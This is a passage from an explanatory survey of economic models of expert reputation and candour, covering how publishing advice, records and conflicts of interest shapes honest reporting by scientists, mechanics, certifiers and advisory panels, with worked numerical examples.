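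Suppose an expert has an average accuracy of 0.8 and everyone thinks a new product is 40% likely to be good. A good impression raises his own estimate to 73%. If he recommends the product, people buy it and find out whether he was right, and his reputation averages 0.48. If he advises against it, nobody buys it, so the market can judge his report only by how plausible it sounds. A bad verdict on a doubtful product sounds plausible, so his reputation rises to 0.52. He therefore advises against a product that he thinks is probably good.

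In the version of the model where buyers learn either everything or nothing, experts with this accuracy report truthfully at any shared belief between 20% and 80% if the truth always comes out. If a bad verdict keeps the truth from coming out, the range shrinks to 50% to 80%. Camara and Dupuis call this a barrier to entry because it hurts new products that people already doubt.

A trusted drug has the opposite problem. If a warning kept the 90% safe drug off the market and nobody ever checked, people would still assume the scientist was probably mistaken, and his reputation would fall to 0.35. Publicity can therefore produce too few warnings about trusted products and too many about unproven ones.

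A better reputation can make the problem worse. Suppose people will try any product that they think is at least 25% likely to be good. If an expert with an average accuracy of 0.65 advises against the 40% product, they lower their estimate only to 26% and try it anyway. His advice will be tested whatever he says, so he reports truthfully. An expert with an accuracy of 0.8 can lower their estimate to 14%, so they don't try the product and never find out whether he was right. Camara and Dupuis call this the guru effect. They find that a rival expert can restore some candour if the rival's opinion may persuade people to try the product.

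Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Dynamic Delegation with Reputation Feedback*, find similar caution in experts who advise one client after another, such as surgeons deciding whether to recommend an operation. A failed operation damages the surgeon's reputation, but advising against operating leaves it unchanged. Patients also follow a trusted surgeon's instructions more carefully, so people are more inclined to blame him when an operation fails. If failures reveal at least as much about ability as successes do, highly regarded experts recommend the risky option less often, and it succeeds more often when they recommend it.

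Experts who expect a long career may give more truthful advice. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025) derives a similar caution when an expert advises only once, and contrasts this with Klein and Mylovanov's 2017 finding that repeated opportunities over a long horizon can restore truthful advice. The most pessimistic results may therefore apply best to experts whose reputation depends on one or two prominent reports.

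### Trusted experts with something to gain

Publishing opinions can still increase candour when the expert is biased. In *Experts, Conflicts of Interest, and Reputation for Ability*, Pavesi and Scotti (2014) model an expert with two aims. He wants the regulator to believe a particular answer, here that the drug is safe, and he wants the market to think him able. The first aim has weight k and the second has weight 1 − k. If only the regulator saw his report, he would always call the drug safe and the regulator would learn nothing.

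Suppose his report is public, k is 0.2, and the drug is equally likely to be safe or harmful. A scientist with a bad impression then reports it only if the gap between his reputation after a correct report and after a wrong one is at least k/(1 − k), or 0.25. The size of the gap depends on how good the market already thinks he is:

| Initial probability that he is good | Average accuracy | Gap in reputation | Reports a bad impression? |
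|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.09 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.31 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.17 | No |

The regulator learns most from experts with middling reputations. People in the market are already nearly certain how good the most respected experts are, so a mistake does little harm to those experts' reputations. If experts had no bias, a better reputation would only widen the range of beliefs at which they tell the truth. Pavesi and Scotti show that with any bias of this kind, the range starts to shrink once reputation passes a certain level.

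Experts' candour also depends on the shared belief about the drug. The most respected scientist in the table would report candidly if everyone thought the drug only 20% likely to be safe, because calling it safe would then be much more likely to embarrass him. As k rises, the shared belief has to lean further against the answer experts favour for them to tell the truth. A regulator should therefore be more willing to rely on a scientist with ties to the company when most people doubt the drug than when most people trust it.

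### What reverses the result

With hard evidence, a scientist earned the same credit for a finding whichever conclusion it supported, and nobody without a finding could claim one. Anyone can state an opinion, so an expert earns credit only if his report turns out to be right or sounds like what an able expert would say. Publication makes an unbiased expert less candid when a false report would earn him a better reputation than the honest one and he cares more about that difference than about the harm to the decision.

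Proof alone would not solve this. Suppose scientists could prove what their trials showed, but the trials were wrong as often as the scientists' impressions, and half of all scientists, good and weaker alike, got no result. For the drug that is 90% likely to be safe, a scientist who showed a worrying result would expect a reputation of 0.35. If he claimed to have no result, he would expect 0.48, even if the people judging him knew that everyone in his position did the same. Scientists would therefore publish reassuring results and hide worrying ones. After a report of no result, the regulator would put the chance of harm at 14% and approve the drug.

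## Theory: experts who want to look impartial or be hired again

An expert whose skill nobody doubts may still worry about seeming to favor someone. Whether this worry makes him more candid depends largely on whether a correct answer could make him look biased.

### Building trust and spending it

In the friend-or-enemy model described earlier, a friend always tells the truth, while an enemy wants the opposite of what is best for his client. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) shows that the enemy builds trust until he would gain more by lying and losing his credibility than by keeping it.

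Suppose an investor must judge whether a share will rise or fall, and then do the same for a second share. He thinks there is a 60% chance that his adviser, who knows the answers, is a friend rather than an enemy. The investor's loss on each share is the square of the gap between the probability he puts on a rise and what happens (1 for a rise, 0 for a fall). An enemy gains whatever the investor loses, so he always lies about the second share. If the two decisions matter equally, an enemy tells the truth about the first share roughly 30% of the time, and a correct first report raises the investor's estimate that the adviser is a friend from 60% to 83%. If the second decision matters more than about nine times as much as the first, an enemy always tells the truth about the first share.

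Publishing the adviser's record can have the same effect as raising the stakes of the second decision. If ten later investors will consult him and can all see how his first report turned out, an enemy tells the first investor the truth and then misleads the other ten. The first investor gains from publication, but the others learn nothing from the record because a friend would have given the same report.

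In this example a single wrong report proves that the adviser is an enemy. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to advisers whose own information may be wrong. Suppose friends are right 75% of the time, so an enemy who always says the opposite of what he believes is right 25% of the time. One wrong forecast then lowers a reputation of 0.6 only to 0.33, and a right one raises it to 0.82. Since any failure might be an honest mistake, an insider or market guru can manipulate prices repeatedly without the public ever being certain of his motives.

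Both models assume that a friend tells the truth. Even a friend who cared about his reputation would have no reason to lie, because an enemy wants people to believe the opposite of the truth, whether the truth is "rise" or "fall", so neither report is typical of an enemy.

### An honest answer that looks biased

A scientist who consults for a drug company has a more predictable bias, because he wants its drugs approved whatever the facts are. Morris (2001) shows in *Political Correctness* that this kind of bias can silence unbiased experts too. His leading example is a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. If the social scientist says so, policy makers may suspect racism and discount any later advice.

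The model fits the drug regulator with one change. Suppose the regulator decides how widely doctors may prescribe a drug, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its loss is again the squared gap between its setting and the truth (1 if the drug is safe, 0 if harmful), so the best setting is the probability that the drug is safe. It consults the same scientist about two drugs and learns the truth about the first before deciding on the second. Each drug is equally likely to be safe or harmful, and the scientist's impression is right 75% of the time. Half of all scientists are unbiased and want what the regulator wants. The other half are friends of the industry and always want the widest possible use.

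When scientists report on the second drug, they no longer have a reason to protect their reputations, so unbiased scientists report truthfully and the industry's friends call every drug safe. The regulator can therefore trust a warning, but the more it suspects a scientist of bias, the more it discounts his report that a drug is safe. An unbiased scientist thus wants a reputation for impartiality simply so that the regulator will listen to him next time.

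Now take the first drug, and suppose that unbiased scientists report truthfully about that one as well. If the industry's friends care equally about both drugs, they again call every drug safe. A scientist who starts with a reputation for impartiality of 0.5 then ends up with one of these:

| The scientist reports | Drug proves safe | Drug proves harmful |
|---|---|---|
| "Safe" | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| "Harmful" | 1 | 1 |

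A scientist loses reputation by correctly calling a drug safe and gains it by wrongly warning against the drug. This incentive differs from the wish to look accurate, which makes an expert side with whichever answer is more likely to prove right.

If an unbiased scientist with a good impression of the first drug falsely warned against it, the regulator's expected loss would rise by 0.222 on that drug but fall by 0.019 on the next, because the regulator would trust him more. He therefore tells the truth unless the second drug is more than about 12 times as important as the first. Above that ratio, the only equilibrium in this example is pooling, so the regulator learns nothing about the first drug.

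As the future becomes more important, an unbiased scientist's candour collapses suddenly rather than declining gradually. Suppose unbiased scientists gave false warnings about a fifth of the drugs they believed safe. The regulator would take warnings less seriously, so one more false warning would do less damage, 0.142 instead of 0.222. It would also gain the scientist slightly more trust, because fewer of the people calling drugs safe would be unbiased. Each false warning thus makes the next one more tempting. In the end even scientists who favour the industry have no reason to call a drug safe, since they would persuade nobody and lose their reputations.

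Morris proves that pooling is the only equilibrium whenever the later decision matters enough to the unbiased adviser, whatever his reason for caring about his reputation. Advice loses all its value only when the current decision matters relatively little, which limits the damage. Advice can also improve when the biased adviser cares about the future. If the industry's friends care ten times as much about the second drug as about the first, they hide a bad impression of the first only about 29% of the time. Their warnings make any warning weaker proof of impartiality, so unbiased scientists can stay candid until the second drug matters nearly 50 times as much to them as the first.

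Morris also compares these outcomes with a case where someone else makes the second decision and cannot see the first report or its result, which is equivalent to keeping the first report secret from later clients. In the example where the industry's friends care equally about both drugs, the regulator's average loss is 0.25 without any advice and 0.229 for each drug with secret advice. If the second drug matters less than 12 times as much as the first, publication leaves the loss on the first drug at 0.229 and lowers the loss on the second to 0.225, because the second decision maker knows more about the adviser. If the second drug matters more than that, publication raises the loss on the first drug to 0.25 and leaves the loss on the second at 0.229.

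The collapse depends on the scientist having only an opinion to offer. If he could later prove what he had known, the wish to look unbiased could keep him truthful. The collapse also depends on everyone knowing which way biased experts lean. If they were equally likely to lean either way, neither "safe" nor "harmful" would make an expert look biased. On questions with many possible answers, though, unbiased experts would still be drawn towards the middle.

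Morris takes the scientist's accuracy as given, but in the table a correct "safe" harms his reputation less than a wrong one, so a scientist who means to be truthful has a reason to check more carefully. Xu (2011), in *Reputational Concern with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, lets the expert pay for better information and finds that an unbiased expert does so only if he cares moderately about his reputation. If he cares little, the extra accuracy isn't worth paying for, and if he cares a lot, he gives the answer that protects his reputation whatever he finds. In the moderate case, a decision maker can be better off when a few experts are biased than when none are.

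### When clients can stay away

Morris's regulator always asks for advice. In *Bad Reputation*, Ely and Välimäki (2003) consider clients who can refuse to consult the expert. They find that the expert's wish to look honest can then make his services worthless.

The expert in the model is a car mechanic. Each car is equally likely to need a new engine or a tune-up, and only he can tell which. An honest mechanic wants the right repair as much as the customer does, while a bad one replaces every engine. Later customers see which repairs he made but never learn whether the cars needed them.

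Suppose a customer gains 1 from the right repair and loses 2 from the wrong one, and one mechanic in ten is bad. If nobody could see a mechanic's earlier repairs, customers would hire him, honest mechanics would do the right work, and each customer would gain 0.85 on average.

When customers can see his record, each new engine doubles the odds that he is bad, because an honest mechanic replaces half the engines and a bad one replaces all of them. After five in a row the probability is 78%, and no customer would risk hiring him. An honest mechanic who has just replaced four in a row therefore wants to give the next car a tune-up whatever it needs, because a single tune-up proves that he isn't bad. Customers can work this out, so they don't hire him after four engines either. An honest mechanic who has replaced three then has the same reason to avoid replacing a fourth, so customers don't hire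 him after three. The same reasoning applies to each earlier customer, including the first, so nobody hires him.

The mechanic must care enough about future business to sacrifice a customer's car for it. With these figures, he must value each period more than three quarters as much as the one before, by the condition in Wolitzky's *Reputation in Markets* (2024). This version of the result assumes that customers always hire a mechanic they know to be honest. Without that assumption, customers may occasionally hire the mechanic, but an honest mechanic's average gain still shrinks towards zero as he becomes more patient.

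Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, looked for the features that produce this outcome. One is that clients who stay away learn nothing new about the expert, so he cannot restore his reputation. Another is that anything he could do to make clients want to hire him carries some risk of looking like the work of a bad expert. The problem persists even if customers later get imperfect information about whether the mechanic's repairs worked. It disappears if customers think it likely enough that the mechanic would do the right repair regardless of his reputation.

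The length of the published record matters too. *Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory* changes the mechanic's story so that customers see only his most recent repairs. If the visible record is short, they never learn enough to turn him away, so he has no reason to distort his work. If it is long, the market still fails. Any length in between that makes the record useful to customers also gives him a reason to distort his work.

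A drug regulator is less exposed to this problem than a motorist who needs one repair. Ely and Välimäki show that the parties can avoid the losses when they all have long-run objectives. An agency that will consult the same scientists for years can tolerate some bad advice while it learns whom to trust, but a motorist who will never return has no reason to do so for the benefit of other customers.

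### When the company reads the report

So far, everyone judging the expert has wanted him to be honest. But many outside experts also need work from the companies they report on, and some of those companies would prefer a softer report. Publishing a candid report earns the expert credit with some readers but loses him business from companies that wanted a softer one.

The earlier example with hard evidence can show how the balance depends on who commissions the work. The scientist there had a bias of 0.7 and a reputation premium of 1, and full candour was worth 0.100 to the regulator. Suppose that if the company learns he has reported harm, it cancels future work worth 0.5 to him. The regulator's gain from his advice is then as follows:

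| Who commissions the trial | Report kept from the public | Report published |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator | 0.051 | 0.016 |
| The company | 0 | 0.016 |

When the regulator commissions the trial, secrecy works better than publication because it shields the scientist from the company. As shown earlier, this holds for any punishment above about 0.31. When the company commissions the trial, it reads the report whether or not it is published, so secrecy gives the scientist no protection and denies him public credit for what he found. In this example, he would hide every harmful finding if the report were kept secret, but would disclose at least the worst if it were published.

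Other companies can also read a published report. If they too stop hiring the scientist, publishing a report the company commissioned makes him more candid only when he values the credit for a finding more than the work he loses from them. How they react depends on what they sell.

Bouvard and Levy (2013), in *Two-sided reputation in certification markets*, study a market where sellers pay a certifier to examine their products. Sellers of good products want a strict certifier, because buyers will pay more for products it approves. Sellers of bad products also want buyers to value the approval, but they want a reasonable chance of getting it. Nobody can sell without a certificate, because buyers would assume that the product was bad.

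Suppose 40 of 100 sellers have a good product, which is worth 1 to buyers, while a bad one is worth nothing. Certification costs 0.2. Owners of good products value keeping them at anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and owners of bad products are glad to sell at any price. The certifier passes every good product and catches some of the bad ones. The number of customers it attracts depends on how many bad products people expect it to catch:

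| Bad products caught | Good sellers who apply | Bad sellers who apply | Total customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 24 | 32 |
| 60% | 12 | 30 | 42 |
| 71% | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| 80% or more | 32 | 0 | 32 |

In Bouvard and Levy's model, a certifier earns most when people think it catches about 71% of bad products. If its reputation is below that level, it has a reason to examine products more carefully. If its reputation is above it, it has a reason to be careless, so that future sellers of bad products will think they have a chance of being certified. The model includes the assumption that buyers and sellers see each verdict and later learn the product's true quality. Without that publicity the certifier would have no reputation to adjust, so publicity makes lax certifiers stricter and very strict ones laxer.

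In this model the certifier can secretly choose how carefully to examine a product, but it cannot change the verdict afterwards. It is therefore tempted to learn less rather than to hide what it knows, even though sellers pay before the examination and the fee is the same for a pass as for a fail. In 2008 the three main credit rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge in advance. If the model is right, this would not remove every reason to be lenient. But the result assumes fixed fees, and a certifier that could charge more as its reputation improved might not mind losing the sellers of bad products.

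Competition can make certifiers stricter or laxer. If each seller can use only one certifier, good sellers choose the more accurate one and bad sellers want to be grouped with them, so having a rival makes a certifier stricter. If sellers can collect certificates from both, each certifier prefers to be laxer than it would be alone, because two strict examinations would deter the bad sellers.

Fees that depend on the verdict tempt experts more directly. Bouvard and Levy describe a model of credit rating agencies by Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in which an agency weighs the profit from inflating a rating now against the reputation it needs for later business. Concern for its reputation makes the agency more truthful but does not guarantee honesty. Suppose an inflated rating earns a fee of 1, an honest one earns nothing, and there is a 20% chance that the inflation will be discovered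 and end the agency's business. The agency stays honest only if its future business is worth at least 5. Publishing ratings helps because investors can compare them with later defaults, but a rise in current fees can still outweigh the risk.

### Telling each audience what it wants to hear

An expert with two audiences may try to please both by showing each something different. Bar-Isaac and Deb (2013), in *(Good and Bad) Reputation for a Servant of Two Masters*, model an expert who does two jobs in each period for two audiences with opposite tastes. Both audiences care about both jobs. Some experts lean towards one audience and some towards the other, and they dislike doing a job against their leaning.

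Suppose the public sees only the first job and the companies see only the second. An expert who values future income highly does the first job to suit the public and the second to suit the companies. Neither audience is fooled, because each expects him to favour the other in the job it cannot see. If an audience pays 1 for each job it expects to suit it, he earns 2 in total. Working against his own leaning in one of the jobs costs him, say, 0.5, which leaves 1.5. He would keep the full 2 by openly serving the side he leans toward in both jobs, but that side would not believe a promise to do so, because he could please the other side in the job it cannot see.

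If both audiences see both jobs, the expert cannot play this double game. He can always show which side he leans towards and earn 2 by serving it, but he may do better with a compromise. If each audience values each compromise job at 0.8, and each job costs him 0.3, two such jobs earn him 2.6 per period. He can keep this up as long as he values the future highly enough.

An evaluator who gives a company a frank memorandum and the public a gentler summary is in a similar position to the expert with separate audiences. Readers of the summary have reason to wonder what the memorandum contains. Giving everyone the same document removes that doubt but may not increase candour. Bar-Isaac and Deb measure the expert's earnings rather than his candour, and a compromise that both sides will pay for could leave out much of what he knows.

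### When lies help to identify biased experts

As Pavesi and Scotti show in *Good Lies*, even complete candour has a drawback for a principal who will need advice again, because it hides which experts are biased.

Suppose a drug is equally likely to be safe or harmful, and approving it is worth 1 if it is safe and −1 if it is harmful. Half of all experts are biased towards approval. Among both biased and unbiased experts, half are able and form correct impressions 90% of the time, while the rest do so 70% of the time. The regulator keeps an expert for a second decision if his first report proves correct, and otherwise hires a new one. At the second decision, biased experts always recommend approval, so their advice is useless.

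If everyone tells the truth the first time, the first decision is worth 0.30 on average. A correct report raises the probability that the expert is able from 0.50 to 0.56, but the probability that he is unbiased stays at 0.50. If biased experts instead hide a quarter of their bad impressions, they make more mistakes, so the regulator replaces them more often. A correct report then raises the probability that the expert is unbiased to 0.52.

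| First reports | Value of first decision | Value of second decision |
|---|---|---|
| All experts truthful | 0.300 | 0.155 |
| Biased experts sometimes lie | 0.263 | 0.161 |

The regulator loses about seven times as much from the lies on the first decision as it gains from them on the second. The lies therefore benefit it overall only if later decisions are much more important than the current one.

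Pavesi and Scotti find that misreporting improves the regulator's later choice of adviser only if biased experts lie more than unbiased ones. When an unbiased scientist gives a false warning to show that he isn't the industry's friend, he also makes it harder for the regulator to recognise skill. They also find that the complete collapse of communication in Morris's model does not occur when ability is uncertain. Experts who care a great deal about their reputations then need to be right as well as to look unbiased, so their advice can still be informative.

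All experts report truthfully only if they care strongly about their careers. The lies that help a regulator learn who is biased arise only when experts care mildly. If publication makes a good reputation more valuable, it can therefore move experts from occasional lies to full candour. This improves the current decision, but the regulator then has to use something other than the reports to find out who is biased.

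## Theory: whether to publish conflicts of interest

Regulators publish their advisers' financial ties so that outsiders can judge the advice, but this also changes how the market judges the advisers' skill. If colleagues know that a scientist consults for a drug company, they may attribute his blank report to loyalty to the company instead of poor skill, so hiding what he found does less damage to his reputation for skill.

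### A bias the market has to guess

In the earlier model of experts who can hide evidence but not invent it, everyone knew the expert's bias. Bourjade and Jullien also analyze the case where only the expert knows it. The regulator and the market know how common each level of bias is, and the market still cares only about the expert's ability.

Blank reports from different experts now look the same, so a blank lowers every expert's reputation by the same amount, z. An expert with bias b hides any harm milder than b − z. Full candour is an equilibrium only if every possible bias is below the limit for a known bias, which was 0.417 in the running example. Even a few experts above the limit prevent it, because the market then suspects that some blanks conceal findings. A blank therefore does less damage to every expert's reputation, including the reputations of experts who would have reported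 everything had the market known how small their bias was.

Suppose that biases are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and keep the earlier numbers: success rates of 80% and 40%, a reputation premium of 1, and drug values spread evenly from −1 to 2. On average, experts then hide a share (1 − z)²/6 of all possible values, and the cost of a blank has to satisfy

z = 0.417 / [1 + (1 − z)²/4]

which gives a z of about 0.380.

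| Expert's bias | Harms he hides if his bias is public | Harms he hides if it is secret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | None | Milder than 0.020 |
| 0.5 | Milder than 0.104 | Milder than 0.120 |
| 0.7 | Milder than 0.345 | Milder than 0.320 |
| 1.0 | Milder than 0.690 | Milder than 0.620 |

Publishing conflicts of interest makes experts more candid if their bias is between 0.38 and about 0.57, and less candid if it is higher. When the market knows that an expert's bias is 0.7, it expects him to hide a good deal, so a blank report leaves him with a reputation of 0.311. If the market has to guess his bias, it allows for the chance that he is one of the less biased experts, who rarely hide anything, so a blank report hurts his reputation more, leaving it at 0.287.

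Bourjade and Jullien prove that this always happens for some range of strong biases, as long as some experts are too biased for full candour. They leave open which policy is better overall, because that depends on how many experts have each level of bias. When biases are spread evenly, the regulator gains an average of 0.0921 from an expert whose bias is secret and 0.0905 from one whose bias is public, compared with 0.100 under full candour. If instead half of all experts have a bias of 0.4 and half have a bias of 2, the heavily biased ones hide every harm under either policy. Publication then does no damage and stops the others from hiding harms milder than about 0.07.

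A regulator can also keep the most conflicted experts off its panels. If it excludes everyone with a bias above 0.7 and publishes nothing about the rest, the penalty for a blank rises from 0.380 to 0.404, and an expert with a bias of 0.6 hides harms only down to −0.196 instead of −0.220. Bourjade and Jullien mention the FDA's upper limit on conflicts as an example. They add that the best scientists often have the strongest ties to industry, so the agency may lose some expertise.

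### When nobody knows which way he leans

Publishing a conflict of interest can backfire even if the expert has no reputation to protect. Li and Liu (2022), in *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest*, study an expert who may have hard evidence and whose client doesn't know which way he is biased.

In the earlier example, a regulator chooses a dose between 0 and 100. Half the time, the scientist's trial establishes the ideal dose, which he can prove or hide. He is equally likely to want a dose 10 points above the ideal or 10 points below it. If his report is blank, the regulator sets the dose at 50. A scientist who wants a higher dose and knows that the ideal is 40 therefore stays silent and gets the dose of 50 he wants. More generally, a scientist who wants a higher dose hides any ideal between 30 and 50, and one who wants a lower dose hides any ideal between 50 and 70.

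Now suppose the regulator learns that the expert wants higher doses. If he reports nothing, the regulator suspects that the ideal dose is low, so it sets the dose at 48. He then hides any evidence that the ideal dose is between 28 and 48. That range is as wide as before, so he discloses no more evidence. When he really has found nothing, the regulator chooses 48 although its best guess should be 50, so knowing about the conflict only makes its decisions worse.

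Disclosure starts to help when the bias is larger. Suppose the scientist wants 25 points more than the ideal. If his bias is secret, he hides his evidence whenever the ideal is between 0 and 50. If it is public, he hides it only when the ideal is below about 41, and the benefit of this outweighs the error that arises when he reports nothing because he has no evidence. Li and Liu find more generally that disclosure hurts when the bias is small and the expert is unlikely to be informed. Disclosure helps if the expert always has evidence.

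The case against publication is stronger when the expert has only an opinion. In *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, Li and Madarász (2008) find that in many situations both the expert and the decision maker are better off if the expert's bias stays hidden than if he must reveal it. Li and Liu note that when the direction of the bias is unknown, this result holds only if the bias is not too large.

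Suppose the scientist always knows the ideal dose but cannot prove it, and wants a dose either 30 points above it or 30 points below it. If the regulator knows the direction of his bias, it learns nothing from him, because the bias exceeds the 25-point limit given earlier. If it doesn't know the direction, it can still learn something from whether he says "high" or "low". A scientist who wants more says "high" whenever the ideal is above 20, while one who wants less says "high" only when it is above 80. The regulator sets a dose of 66 when it hears "high" and 34 when it hears "low". Its root-mean-square error is 24 points, compared with 29 if it ignored him.

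Keeping the direction of an expert's bias secret works because the two possible leanings partly cancel. If the regulator knows that an expert is biased upward, it discounts a report of "high" until the report means nothing. If it doesn't know the direction, "high" is more credible because it may come from an expert who would have preferred to say "low". In an earlier paper in this line of work, *To Disclose or Not to Disclose*, Li (2003) finds that when the direction is unknown, disclosing it never benefits either party. The decision maker does better when the two leanings are more evenly balanced.

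*Communicating Bias* (Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and Shekhar, 2024) models an expert who can declare whether his bias is high or low before he learns the facts. A lone expert never declares it truthfully in a way that affects the advice, because whatever the decision maker offers in return, an expert with one of the two biases would rather claim to have the other. Two experts competing for the job may do so. A public register of conflicts therefore needs someone to check what experts declare.

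Not every model favours hiding the conflict of interest. Chung and Harbaugh modelled a salesperson who recommends one of two products to a customer who may buy neither, and tested the model in the laboratory. If the customer knows that one product pays a higher commission, he discounts a recommendation for it and more often buys nothing. Biased salespeople lie more when the customer is unsure about the commission.

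It also matters whether the adviser can commit in advance to what he will reveal. *Advisors with Hidden Motives* (Onuchic 2021) models a seller who has evidence about each product and earns more on some than on others. If customers can't see his commissions, he steers them by hiding some good news about products that pay him little and some bad news about products that pay him well. To steer them, he has to tell them something. Once customers can see the commissions, he can no longer steer them and can only try to raise total sales. If bad news then loses him more sales than equally strong good news gains, he reveals nothing.

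That result assumes that the scientist commits to a disclosure rule before seeing the evidence, as a rating firm with a published method might. If he decides case by case, publishing his motives always makes him disclose more, although it can give him less reason to look for evidence. Onuchic's seller, unlike the scientist, always has evidence, so customers who know his motives can take silence as bad news, as the buyers of Grossman's apples do.

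### Publishing a count

A regulator that consults a panel can name each expert's conflict, hide the conflicts, or publish only how many members lean each way, for example that six of the ten lean towards approval. *Anonymous Accountability* (Lukyanov and Salakhov, 2026) compares this third option, called composition disclosure, with the other two.

In their model, each member privately forms an opinion on whether a drug is safe or harmful. He also has an interest in one of the two answers, and an auditor can verify which. Half of all experts have an interest in each answer, whether or not the drug is safe. A member who reports against his interest loses something, such as a sponsor's goodwill, and only he knows how much. Unlike bias in the earlier models, this loss depends on what he reports, not on what the regulator decides. He also values his reputation for ability, but doesn't know how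 able he is.

The auditor first announces the disclosure rule. Members then file sealed reports without consulting one another, and nobody may abstain. Once every report is in, the auditor follows the rule and releases either nothing about conflicts, each member's conflict by name, or only the number of conflicts. The regulator then makes its decision, the truth about the drug becomes known, and the market judges each member by his report. Reports are signed under all three rules, so only the conflicts can be kept secret.

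A member faces a dilemma only when his evidence conflicts with his interest. He then reports the evidence only if doing so improves his expected reputation by enough to outweigh what he loses by reporting it. Lukyanov and Salakhov call this improvement the career return to reporting against one's interest.

### The excuse effect

Suppose that good experts form correct opinions 75% of the time and weaker ones 55%, and that half are good, so opinions are right 65% of the time on average. Suppose also that the market expects members whose evidence conflicts with their interest to report the evidence in 20% of cases. A member in this position ends up with the following probability of being good, in the market's eyes:

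| His report | Conflicts named | Conflicts secret |
|---|---|---|
| Against his interest, proves right | 0.577 | 0.519 |
| Against his interest, proves wrong | 0.357 | 0.479 |
| Convenient, proves right | 0.511 | 0.519 |
| Convenient, proves wrong | 0.489 | 0.479 |
| Average if he reports his evidence | 0.500 | 0.505 |
| Average if he gives the convenient answer | 0.496 | 0.493 |

The career return is 0.0037 with named conflicts and 0.0120 with secret ones, more than three times as much.

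Publishing a member's conflict of interest limits the damage to his reputation when he gives a convenient report that turns out to be wrong. Biased experts of any ability would have said the same, so the market learns little about his skill from the mistake. In the table, this excuse effect reduces the damage from 0.021 to 0.011. It weakens a deterrent to convenient reports, even though such reports persuade nobody when the conflict is known.

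Publishing conflicts of interest also removes an advantage that candid members have under secrecy. If the market can't tell who is following the evidence, it compares each member with the whole panel, whose reports are right only 53% of the time because most conflicted members report whatever suits their interests. A member who follows his evidence is right 65% of the time, so he looks good by comparison. Once his conflict is public, the market can tell that a report against his interest reflects evidence and expects such reports to be right 65% of the time, so on average he gains nothing.

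As candour becomes rare, the ratios between these effects approach whole numbers. With named conflicts, a convenient answer lowers a member's expected reputation by 1 unit and an inconvenient one leaves it unchanged, so the return to giving the inconvenient answer is 1. With secret conflicts, the convenient answer lowers it by 2 units and the inconvenient one raises it by 2, for a return of 4. With a published count and a very large panel, the convenient answer again lowers it by 2 but the inconvenient one raises it by 3, for a return of 5. The 1:4:5 ratio does not depend on how accurate the experts are or how many of them are good.

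### Why the count needs a large panel

The extra unit comes from comparing the reports with the count. Suppose the auditor reveals that 25 of 50 members lean towards "safe", but 26 members said "safe". At least one of those 26 must have reported against his interest. Nobody can tell which, so all 26 become somewhat more likely to have been following evidence, and the market gives each of them more credit if "safe" proves right. A member who reports against his interest helps create this discrepancy. If the conflicts were secret, 26 reports of "safe" would not show that anyone had reported against his interest.

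In a small panel the count reveals too much. With one member it is the same as naming his conflict. In a panel of three, there is a one in four chance that all the members lean the same way, and then the count identifies everyone's interest and everyone has his excuse back. Lukyanov and Salakhov derive an exact formula for a panel of N members, still for the case where candour is rare. The career return under composition disclosure is the return under secrecy multiplied by

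g_N = 5/4 − 5/(2N) + (N + 5)/(N · 2^(N+1))

| Members | Conflicts named | Conflicts secret | Count published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.001 |
| 50 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.20 |

Publishing only the number of conflicts gives better incentives than naming who has them in any panel of two or more. It gives better incentives than secrecy only in panels of at least ten, and at ten the advantage is less than a tenth of one per cent. That threshold is specific to this symmetric model with two answers, so either policy could be better for a real committee of ten. Even in a panel of 50, most of the count's improvement over named conflicts comes from withholding the names, which secrecy also does.

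The differences in return between the three rules shrink as candour becomes more common. If every member reported his evidence, the market would learn nothing about anyone's ability from conflicts, and the returns would be equal.

### From better incentives to actual candour

A higher return to candour matters only if it leads some experts to report against their interests. Suppose the experts are those in the example, the reputation premium is 1, and the cost of reporting against one's interest is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.067. If the market expects candour in 1 of every 1,000 conflicted cases, candour occurs in about 0.9 per 1,000 under secrecy and about 0.2 when conflicts are named. Both rates are below the expected one, so the expectation falls too, and the only equilibrium of the kind Lukyanov and Salakhov study is pooling, in which members' reports follow their interests.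 If a panel of 50 publishes the number of conflicts, the same expectation produces about 1.08 candid cases per 1,000. This exceeds the expected rate, so candour can sustain itself and an informative equilibrium exists. With these numbers, the argument works only for panels of at least 18 members.

In one such equilibrium, about 1.7 members of a very large panel report against their interest on average, and this number doesn't grow with the panel. The regulator does best to approve the drug if more members said "safe" than lean that way, which makes it right about 64% of the time. If conflicts were secret, these few candid reports would be useless, because the regulator couldn't distinguish them from chance variation in how many members lean each way.

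That is better than tossing a coin, but a single expert who always reported his evidence would be right 65% of the time. The regulator therefore does about as well with a panel of several hundred as with one candid expert.

The result also holds only within a narrow range. In this example, the most an expert could lose by being candid must be between about 0.066 and 0.075. Above that range, the count creates no candour of this sort even in a huge panel. Below it, full candour is an equilibrium under all three rules, including the one that names conflicts. The range narrows as experts become more accurate and disappears when their opinions are right more than about 72% of the time on average. The result would therefore not hold for the experts in the earlier drug example, who were right 80% of the time.

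Pooling also remains possible when the auditor publishes the count. If everyone expects members to repeat their interests, no member has a reason to do otherwise. Lukyanov and Salakhov argue that this equilibrium is fragile. They suppose that each conflicted member has a tiny chance of being forced to report his evidence. Under secrecy or named conflicts, candour stays close to zero. Under composition disclosure, in a large enough panel and within the same range of costs, those few forced reports make it worthwhile for other members to report their evidence too, and every equilibrium of this type is informative. The argument doesn't show how a real panel would reach such an equilibrium or how long that would take.

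### What readers lose without the names

In this model, a count of how many members lean each way is no worse a guide to the advice than a list of names, even though it may not show which members reported against their interests. Suppose two members say "safe" and one says "harmful", and the auditor reveals that one leans towards "safe" and two towards "harmful". One member who leans towards "harmful" may have reported against his interest while the other two followed theirs, or all three may have reported against their interests.

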